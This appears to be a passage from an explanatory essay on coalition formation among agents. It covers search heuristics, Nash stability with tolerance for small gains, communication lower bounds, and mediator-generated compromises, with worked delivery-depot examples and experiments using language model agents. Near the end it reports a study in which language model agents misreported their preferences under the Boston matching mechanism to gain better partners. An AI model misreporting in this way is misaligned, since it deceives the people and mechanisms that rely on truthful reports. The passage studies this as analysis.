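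In small tests with a known optimum, SALDAE found it in 91% of cases when the values followed an exponential distribution, compared with 7% for PICS and 5% for CSG-UCT, two older heuristics. SALDAE used 10 processor cores, PICS 20 and CSG-UCT one, but SALDAE also beat CSG-UCT when it had only one core. With thousands of agents nobody knows the optimum, so the researchers could only compare the heuristics with each other, and even the best result might still be far below the optimum.

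The 1999 theorem limits only what an algorithm can guarantee, so SALDAE's success is consistent with it. A heuristic may find the best partition early, but without assumptions about the values, it can't prove this until it has examined every coalition. Giving up the proof saves far more work than accepting a lower guaranteed value.

### Ignoring small gains

Self-interested agents may care less about the total than about whether they can do better elsewhere. A partition is Nash-stable if no agent would gain by moving on its own to another coalition or by working alone. Agents can search for such a partition by taking turns, each moving whenever it would gain. The search can take a very long time if they keep moving for tiny gains, and compromise can shorten it considerably.

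Suppose ten delivery firms share depots, and each pair of firms has an amount, between −10 and 10, that both gain when they are at the same depot. The potential is the sum of these amounts over all pairs that share a depot, counting each pair once. When a firm moves, it loses its amounts with its old partners and gains those with its new ones. The other pairs are unaffected, so the potential changes by exactly as much as the firm's profit.

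Ten firms make 45 pairs, so the potential always lies between −450 and 450, and its range Δ is at most 900. Now let each firm ignore gains below some amount ε. Every move then raises the potential by at least ε, so the firms can make at most

Δ/ε

moves. With ε = 5, that is 180 moves. If they moved for gains as small as a millionth, the limit would be 900 million. They might stop much earlier, but the argument could no longer promise it.

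Each firm compromises by staying at a depot slightly worse for it than the best one it could move to. When the process ends, no firm can gain 5 or more by moving alone. The number of moves also grows slowly. With 20 firms, Δ is at most 3,800, so the process takes at most 760 moves. Before each move, a firm has to compare only the existing depots and the option of being alone, so the firms can skip most of the coalitions they could form.

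The total profit may still be far from the best possible. The process can end at a partition that several firms could improve by moving together, even though none of them could do so alone.

### When agents chase each other

The argument fails if the game has no potential. Suppose A earns 10 alone, B earns 2 alone, and together they earn 12, which they split equally. B gains 4 by joining A, but A then gains 4 by leaving, which returns them to where they started. A potential would have to rise with both moves and yet return to its original value, which is impossible.

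Ignoring small gains doesn't help these two unless ε is greater than 4, and with a tolerance that large they stop wherever they happen to be. A simpler solution is to let A refuse B, as the protocol of Kraus and colleagues does.

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* cites a 2004 result by Coralio Ballester that finding a Nash-stable partition is NP-hard in general for hedonic games like this one, where agents care only about their own partners. Letting agents ignore small gains doesn't remove the difficulty. If all the payoffs are whole numbers, every gain is at least 1, so the problem is exactly as hard when agents ignore gains below 1.

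The paper's own guarantee uses the total value of all coalitions as the potential and assumes that every improving move raises it. In the example of A and B, the total is 12 whether they are together or apart, so this assumption doesn't hold. Where it does hold, the agents must eventually stop moving. The paper also gives a polynomial limit on the number of moves, but this would require each move to raise the total by some minimum amount. Its assumptions only set a minimum difference between the values per member of coalitions that the same agent could join, so the total could still rise in much smaller steps.

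### Language models that change their minds

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, from April 2026, also reports an experiment in which six language model agents formed coalitions to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. The agents were two copies each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, every agent considered whether to stay or move, and at most one moved. An episode ended when every agent chose to stay, or after 30 rounds.

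The researchers divided the 2,400 episodes equally among six methods. Under the greedy method, an agent joined whichever coalition offered the highest immediate value per member. One method asked the model for a direct answer, another asked it to reason step by step, and a third took a majority vote over several lines of reasoning. Coalition-of-Thought, a structured prompt, had the model compare the members' skills, gaps, expected performance and coordination costs before choosing.

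| Method | Stable outcomes | Average rounds | Accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random groups | 28.3% | None | 0.58 |
| Greedy joining | 52.1% | 6.8 | 0.69 |
| Direct question | 41.8% | 18.3 | 0.72 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 58.4% | 14.2 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote | 62.7% | 13.1 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought | 73.2% | 11.4 | 0.81 |

Greedy joining was the fastest method, but barely half of its outcomes were stable. The structured prompt took about two thirds more rounds and produced stable outcomes much more often. The direct question was both slower and less stable than either, so slower methods were not always more stable. Counting rounds understates the computation the structured prompt needs, since the model has to write out its reasoning. Checking whether one partition is stable takes about 30 queries to the models.

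The study estimates ε at 0.15 for GPT-4, 0.14 for Claude 3 and 0.22 for Llama 3. This ε measures inconsistency, since a model chooses almost at random between two coalitions whose values differ by less than ε. An agent that deliberately ignores small gains would stay in its current coalition in such a case, but an inconsistent agent may move, possibly to a worse one. The potential can then fall as well as rise, so the limit of Δ/ε moves no longer applies.

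In one episode with the direct question, an agent repeatedly joined and left the same coalition. Across all episodes, agents gave the same answer to a repeated question 64% of the time with the direct question and 86% of the time with the structured prompt. A designer could turn some of this inconsistency into tolerance by keeping an agent in its coalition unless it chose to move several times in a row.

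The percentages of stable outcomes are hard to interpret, though. The study values a coalition by adding up the best skills among its members and subtracting a coordination cost. By this formula and the published skill scores, every agent earns most alone. For example, the first GPT-4 agent would get about 0.57 alone but only 0.19 in its best pair. The only Nash-stable partition is therefore six separate agents, and a truly greedy agent would have chosen to be alone immediately.

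The researchers checked stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, so the percentages show how often the agents said they were content. Agents that answer more consistently will look more stable even if they misjudge what the coalitions are worth. The researchers expect newer models to be more consistent but didn't test any.

### Settling for any acceptable coalition

The agents in Kraus and colleagues' work, like those in Aknine and Shehory's, don't need the best partition, so the 1999 theorem doesn't apply to them. An agent can stop as soon as it finds a coalition that meets its demands and that its partners accept. With a cap on coalition size, it can check all its options in polynomial time.

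The problem becomes hard again if every agent must be in a group. Suppose nine agents must form groups of three, and the only groups that all their members accept are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {1, 4, 7}. If 1, 4 and 7 form a group first, the other six have no acceptable group. The greedy argument above guarantees at least a third of the largest possible number of groups, and here the agents get exactly a third.

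If agents 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 lowered their demands enough to accept {2, 3, 5} and {6, 8, 9}, every agent would have a group. Compromise works here because it adds the right groups to the list of acceptable ones. In general, deciding whether all the agents can be divided into acceptable groups of three is NP-hard, and the problem can be just as hard with a longer list as with a shorter one. It is certain to become easy only when agents accept so many groups that almost any choice leaves the others with partners.

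### Messages that no protocol can avoid

Agents with private information also have to communicate. Procaccia and Rosenschein proved a lower bound on how much they must communicate, in a model where each agent holds a fixed amount of information and sees every message. Suppose eleven agents each hold either one unit of a resource or none, and a task needs seven units. Agent A, which holds one, can earn something only if at least six of the other ten also hold one.

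There are 210 cases in which exactly six of the ten agents hold a unit, and A earns something in each of them. No two of these cases can lead to exactly the same messages. If two did, any mixture of them, with each agent's holding taken from one case or the other, would lead to those messages too. But some agent holds a unit in the first case and none in the second. Taking that agent's holding from the second case and all the others from the first leaves only five units, so A earns nothing. The same messages would then have to indicate both that A earns something and that it earns nothing.

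Each of the 210 cases needs its own sequence of messages. Seven bits allow only 128 sequences, so the agents need at least eight bits in the worst case. Ten bits would be enough if each of the others announced what it held, so a clever protocol can save at most two bits. This kind of argument shows why communication has to grow in proportion to the number of agents under the Shapley value and similar rules, and even for deciding whether the core is empty, but it doesn't cover the kernel.

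A can't avoid this minimum by accepting less, because the minimum already applies to the least demanding question A could ask, which is whether it will earn anything at all. The minimum still grows in proportion to the number of agents if an all-knowing outsider announces the answer and the agents only have to verify it. Games with special structure can require less communication. In some, the other agents can do almost nothing without one particular agent, so if A announces whether it is that agent, everyone can work out A's payoff from that single bit.

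These results concern particular ways of dividing the payoff. Agents that need only agree on an acceptable outcome may have to communicate much more, because their lists of acceptable outcomes may be very long. Suppose two agents in a group of ten have to agree on one of the 115,975 partitions of the group, and each has a private list of those it accepts. In the worst case, they need at least 115,975 bits to find out whether their lists have anything in common.

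The reasoning is the same as before. There are 2¹¹⁵⁹⁷⁵ cases, one for every possible list, in which the second agent accepts exactly the partitions that the first rejects. If two of these cases produced the same messages, combining the first agent's list from one with the second agent's list from the other would produce those messages too. In at least one of the two possible combinations, both agents would accept some partition but wrongly conclude that they had none in common. The messages must therefore be different in every case, which takes 115,975 bits.

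A large enough compromise removes this worst case. Suppose both agents lower their demands until each accepts at least three quarters of all partitions. The first agent proposes partitions at random from its list until the second accepts one. The second rejects at most a quarter of all partitions, which is at most a third of the first agent's list, so they need no more than 1.5 proposals on average. Naming a partition takes 17 bits and answering takes one, so the agents exchange about 27 bits on average instead of almost 116,000, whatever their lists contain.

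In Aknine and Shehory's example with seven coalition structures, each of the two agents rejected only one of the six alternatives to the reference state, so at least four had to be acceptable to both. To guarantee a common option, each agent must compromise more as the number of agents grows. Ten agents are certain to have an acceptable partition in common only if each rejects fewer than a tenth of the partitions. Agents that compromise less may still agree quickly in practice, but only if their preferences happen to overlap.

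However much agents compromise, they still have to tell each other that they agree. Under the protocol of Kraus and colleagues, 16 agents that form four coalitions of four send 24 messages if every first proposal succeeds, compared with up to 96 in a single round when all 16 make proposals. Compromise can reduce the total towards 24 but not below it. The buyers in Lerman and Shehory's market make no proposals, but each still has to contact a vendor, so the number of messages grows at least in proportion to the number of buyers.

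## Compromises proposed by a mediator

In the concession protocol of Aknine and Shehory, agents search for acceptable compromises themselves. A mediator could do this instead, by proposing a point between two coalitions and asking the members to vote on joining a new coalition there. The manager in the 2003 auctions was also a trusted third party, but it only passed on the agents' own proposals.

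### Replacing the status quo

In *United for Change*, Elkind, Grossi and colleagues (2020) model a community that wants to replace the status quo with a more popular policy. The status quo, the proposals and each agent's ideal are points in a metric space, a set with a distance between any two points. An agent approves a proposal if it is closer to the agent's ideal point than the status quo is. A coalition is a group of agents that support the same proposal, with no task to do and no payment to divide.

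Agents want to support a winning proposal, so they prefer larger coalitions. They can change coalitions in four ways.

| Move | What happens | Most moves with *n* agents | Where the agents always find the most popular proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | One agent joins a coalition at least as large as its own | n² | Not even on a line |
| Follow | A whole coalition adopts another's proposal | n² | On a line |
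| Merge | Two coalitions unite behind a new proposal | n² | On a line or a tree-shaped network |
| Compromise | Those members of two coalitions who approve a new proposal unite behind it | 2ⁿ | Also in the plane and in higher dimensions |

A compromise can leave dissenters behind, but the new coalition must be larger than both of the old ones.

The n² limit comes from adding up the squares of the coalition sizes. If an agent leaves a coalition of size *x* for one of size *y*, and *y* is at least as large as *x*, the sum rises by 2 + 2(*y* − *x*). The sum cannot exceed n², so the agents must eventually stop moving. This argument fails for compromises because a compromise can lower the sum. For example, if two coalitions of five become a coalition of six and two leftover pairs, the sum falls from 50 to 44.

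*Complexity of Deliberative Coalition Formation* (Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg, 2022) proves the limit of 2ⁿ moves for compromises among n agents. It also shows that the number of moves can grow exponentially, roughly as 2^(√n/2), if agents make compromises in an unfortunate order. In a Euclidean space, such as the plane, n² + 1 moves are enough if agents follow a suitable order. 2^(√n/2) exceeds n² + 1 only above about 2,000 agents, and the proof of exponential growth uses as many dimensions as there are agents. The paper leaves open whether the process can be this slow in the plane.

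When a proposal is a package of yes-or-no decisions, a compromise between two coalitions may not be enough. In an example with three policies, 100 denotes the package that changes only the first, and the distance between two packages is the number of decisions that differ. One agent supports its ideal package, 100. Two agents with ideal packages 010 and 110 support 010, and two with ideal packages 001 and 101 support 001. Three of the five agents approve 100, but each is in a different coalition. Any two coalitions contain at most two of these agents, so a compromise on 100 between two coalitions would produce a coalition no larger than an existing one. The agents need a three-way compromise. With four policies, they may need to involve five coalitions at once, and this number can grow exponentially with the number of policies.

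### One merger, step by step

Elkind and colleagues don't specify how agents find a compromise. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation*, Briman, Shapiro and Talmon (2025) use a mediator to find one. Every agent starts in a coalition of its own. The mediator calculates the centre of all the coalitions' points, weighted by size, and picks one coalition at random with probability proportional to e^(*wt*), where *t* is the coalition's distance from the centre divided by the largest such distance. The designer sets *w* between −1 and 1. At *w* = 1, the outermost coalition is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one at the centre, and at *w* = 0 all are equally likely. The mediator then pairs the chosen coalition with its nearest neighbour.

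Suppose seven delivery firms want to replace a shared depot at (0, 0), with distances in kilometres. J, K and L support a site at (1, 6), while M and N support one at (11, 1). Each site is the average of its supporters' ideal points. The mediator proposes the average of the two sites, weighted by the number of members:

(3 · (1, 6) + 2 · (11, 1))/5 = (5, 4).

| Firm | Ideal site | Distance to the site it supports now | Distance to (5, 4) | Distance to the old depot | Vote |
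|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | (2, 8) | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.2 | Yes |
| K | (4, 6) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 7.2 | Yes |
| L | (−3, 4) | 4.5 | 8.0 | 5.0 | No |
| M | (12, 3) | 2.2 | 7.1 | 12.4 | Yes |
| N | (10, −1) | 2.2 | 7.1 | 10.0 | Yes |

J, K, M and N form a new coalition. They are four of the seven firms, so the process stops, and L is left supporting (1, 6). J, M and N all accept a site that suits them less than the one they supported before, because they compare it with the old depot, which serves as the reference state.

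The proposed point is the size-weighted average of the two sites, which minimises the size-weighted sum of squared distances to them. Briman and colleagues mistakenly say that it minimises the size-weighted sum of distances. That sum is smallest at the larger coalition's own site, (1, 6), so minimising it would never require the larger coalition to compromise.

### Accommodating voters and coalition discipline

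In the probabilistic version of the model, an agent may accept a proposal that is worse for it than the status quo. It does so with probability

2/(σ√(2π)) · e^(−*d*²/(2σ²)),

where *d* is its distance from the proposal. With σ = 10, L would accept (5, 4) with a probability of 5.8%. Briman and colleagues treat a larger σ as more altruistic, but with σ = 30 the probability falls to 2.6%. A larger σ makes agents more likely to accept distant proposals and less likely to accept nearby ones.

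Under "coalition discipline", nobody leaves a coalition unless enough of its members approve the proposal. Suppose the firms require unanimity. L's refusal then keeps J and K at (1, 6), but M and N both approve (5, 4) and move there without gaining any partners. If the mediator keeps pairing these two coalitions, M and N move again to (2.6, 5.2). On the third proposal, L accepts but N refuses. On the fourth, L and N both refuse, so nobody moves, and the mediator will keep proposing the same point to this pair.

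Yet all five firms would approve a depot at (1, 2). The mediator never proposes this location because it considers only points on the line between the two coalitions' sites. The guarantee that compromises succeed in the plane does not apply, since it assumes that agents find a compromise whenever one exists.

L and N could break the deadlock if they sometimes accepted a site slightly worse for them than the old depot. Even a few percent chance of accepting such a site helps when the mediator can repeat its proposal thousands of times.

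### Simulations in the plane and on texts

The simulations in the plane used a 200-by-200 square and between 10 and 1,000 agents, with 100 runs for each combination of settings. Briman and colleagues counted the proposals needed for one coalition to contain at least half of the agents, and stopped any run that reached 10,000 proposals.

The researchers also ran the process on sentences of at most 15 words about dealing with global warming, again with 10 to 1,000 agents and 50 runs per combination of settings. GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote the agents' ideal sentences. The Universal Sentence Encoder turned each sentence into 512 numbers so that the mediator could measure distances between sentences and average them. For each proposal, GPT-3.5 wrote ten sentences combining those of the two coalitions, and the mediator chose the one closest to their weighted average. GPT-3.5 only drafted text,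 unlike the language model agents in the earlier experiment, which chose their own coalitions.

The table gives the number of proposals that the paper's regression formulas predict at *w* = 0. The predictions for the plane assume evenly spread ideal points and voters that never accept anything worse than the status quo.

| Agents | Fewest possible | Texts | Plane, no discipline | Plane, with discipline |
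|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 |
| 30 | 14 | 26 | 41 | 56 |
| 50 | 24 | 46 | 72 | 98 |

Each proposal can join only two coalitions, so uniting five single agents takes at least four proposals. The formulas probably describe only smaller groups and should not be extended to 1,000 agents, because the results behind them don't include groups nearly that large.

On texts, the number of proposals is close to *n* − 4. If agents accepted every proposal, each one would reduce the number of coalitions by one, and *n* − 4 proposals would leave four coalitions. The agents therefore seem to have accepted nearly every draft. One published run, with ten sentences on minority rights, fits this pattern exactly, as six mergers left four coalitions. Five agents ended up supporting "Participate in protests to show solidarity", including one that had started with a sentence about supporting minority-owned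 businesses. The mediator may look more efficient with these agents than it would with a real community, which might accept fewer proposals.

In the plane, discipline was the main obstacle to convergence, multiplying the odds of non-convergence by about 200. Raising σ by 10, which made voters more accommodating, cut those odds by about 80%. Briman and colleagues write that every run converged unless discipline was combined with strict voters. Their regression contradicts this, because the estimated effect of σ would have been infinite if runs with accommodating voters had always converged. But with discipline, the final proposal was on average about 10 units closer to its supporters' ideal points.

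Among groups with discipline, raising σ by 10 increased the average number of proposals by about four, possibly because the average covers only runs that converged. Accommodating voters can slowly finish some difficult runs that strict voters never would, and these runs raise the average.

Every run in the plane had at least one acceptable proposal. Any line through the status quo that misses all the ideal points has at least half of the agents on one side, and those agents all approve a small enough step in their direction. However, such a step may be hardly better than the status quo, and the number of supporters doesn't measure how much anybody gains from a proposal.

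### What the mediator has to know

The agents exchange very few messages under this system. In the minority-rights run, the six successful proposals went to a total of 18 recipients, who returned 18 votes. Ten more messages, to tell the mediator each agent's ideal sentence, bring the total to 46. Ten agents in Aknine and Shehory's experiment sent thousands of coalition structures, but they had to agree unanimously on who does which tasks, which is much harder than getting half of ten agents to support a sentence.

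The mediator must know every agent's ideal point. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that this would also let it calculate the best coalitions directly. In the plane, it can easily do this by rotating a line around the status quo, counting the agents on each side, and proposing a small step towards the larger group. The mediator therefore doesn't need dozens of votes to find a popular proposal, although a community may still want votes so that nobody joins a coalition without consenting.

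Calculating a proposal centrally becomes harder with more dimensions. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg prove that finding the most popular proposal is NP-hard in general, and that even finding a compromise between two coalitions has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP. The mediator avoids this difficulty by calculating one average, but the vote may fail and the average is not guaranteed to be the most popular proposal.

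When 100 agents are choosing a text in a 512-dimensional Euclidean space, there is almost always some point that all of them prefer to the status quo, but there may be no readable sentence at that point. The language model therefore has to write candidates, and the quality of its drafts affects the number of votes. With the best of three similar prompts, each asking for ten drafts, the mediator needed 4.8 proposals on average. Asking for one draft instead of ten raised this to 7.5, and using random sentences raised it to 41.8. Writing ten drafts reduced the number of votes by about a third, but the mediator had to obtain and compare about 48 sentences instead of 7.5.

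These savings also depend on whether distances between sentences reflect what people want. The encoder might put "Build more nuclear plants" close to "Build no more nuclear plants" because they share most of their words. The simulated votes were based on the same distances the mediator used to choose its drafts, so the simulations could not reveal such mistakes. Briman and colleagues leave tests with real communities to future work.

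*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* describes a mediator that needs less information, asking each agent only for the direction in which it would most like to move. M would give the direction from the current proposal to its ideal site, without revealing how far away that site is. Under certain mathematical conditions, the method always reaches a point from which no small step would improve the outcome for everyone. It gives the agents more privacy, but the mediator has to ask again as the proposal moves, which cancels part of the reduction in communication.

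### When agents misreport

Agents can benefit from giving the mediator false information. Suppose M reports its ideal site as (27, 3) instead of the true (12, 3). The average for M and N moves from (11, 1) to (18.5, 1), which N still prefers to the old depot. If the mediator pairs the same coalitions as before, it now proposes (8, 4) instead of (5, 4). J, K and N still approve, and M's distance from the new depot falls from 7.1 to 4.1 kilometres, while J's rises from 5.0 to 7.2. M can exaggerate a lot, but the vote sets a limit because J will refuse anything worse than the old depot.

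*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) describes the same weakness in expert panels that average their members' estimates. A member who thinks the others' estimates are too low can pull the average up by reporting a number higher than its real estimate.

Taking the median of each coordinate would block M's trick, because the median site for the five firms stays at (4, 4) if M reports 27 instead of 12. But this protection may not carry over to texts. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies a median rule for combining several people's preferences. Under this rule, honest reporting is each person's best strategy when people state their preferences directly, but generally not when an algorithm has to estimate them from data. A mediator that infers what people want from sample sentences would have to make such estimates.

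Language model agents might well exploit such opportunities. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that knew everybody's preferences misreported their own under the Boston mechanism, a matching rule open to manipulation. Some had a high chance of getting a partner they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by reporting truthfully. Misreporting often backfired under EADA, a more complicated rule.

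A median doesn't stop agents from voting dishonestly, either. In the original merger, without discipline, J could refuse (5, 4) even though it prefers that site to the old depot. K, M and N would then form a coalition of three, one short of a majority. If the mediator next paired them with J and L, it would propose (3.4, 4.8), and everyone except L would accept. J would free ride on the others' compromise, reducing its distance from 5.0 to 3.5 kilometres at the expense of M and N.

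If K holds out in the same way, however, the first vote brings together only M and N, and the firms need more proposals to reach a majority. Elkind and colleagues assume that agents truthfully report which proposals they support, and Briman and colleagues leave strategic misreporting to future research. The limits on the number of moves and the simulated counts of proposals therefore do not apply to self-interested agents that misreport or hold out for a better offer.
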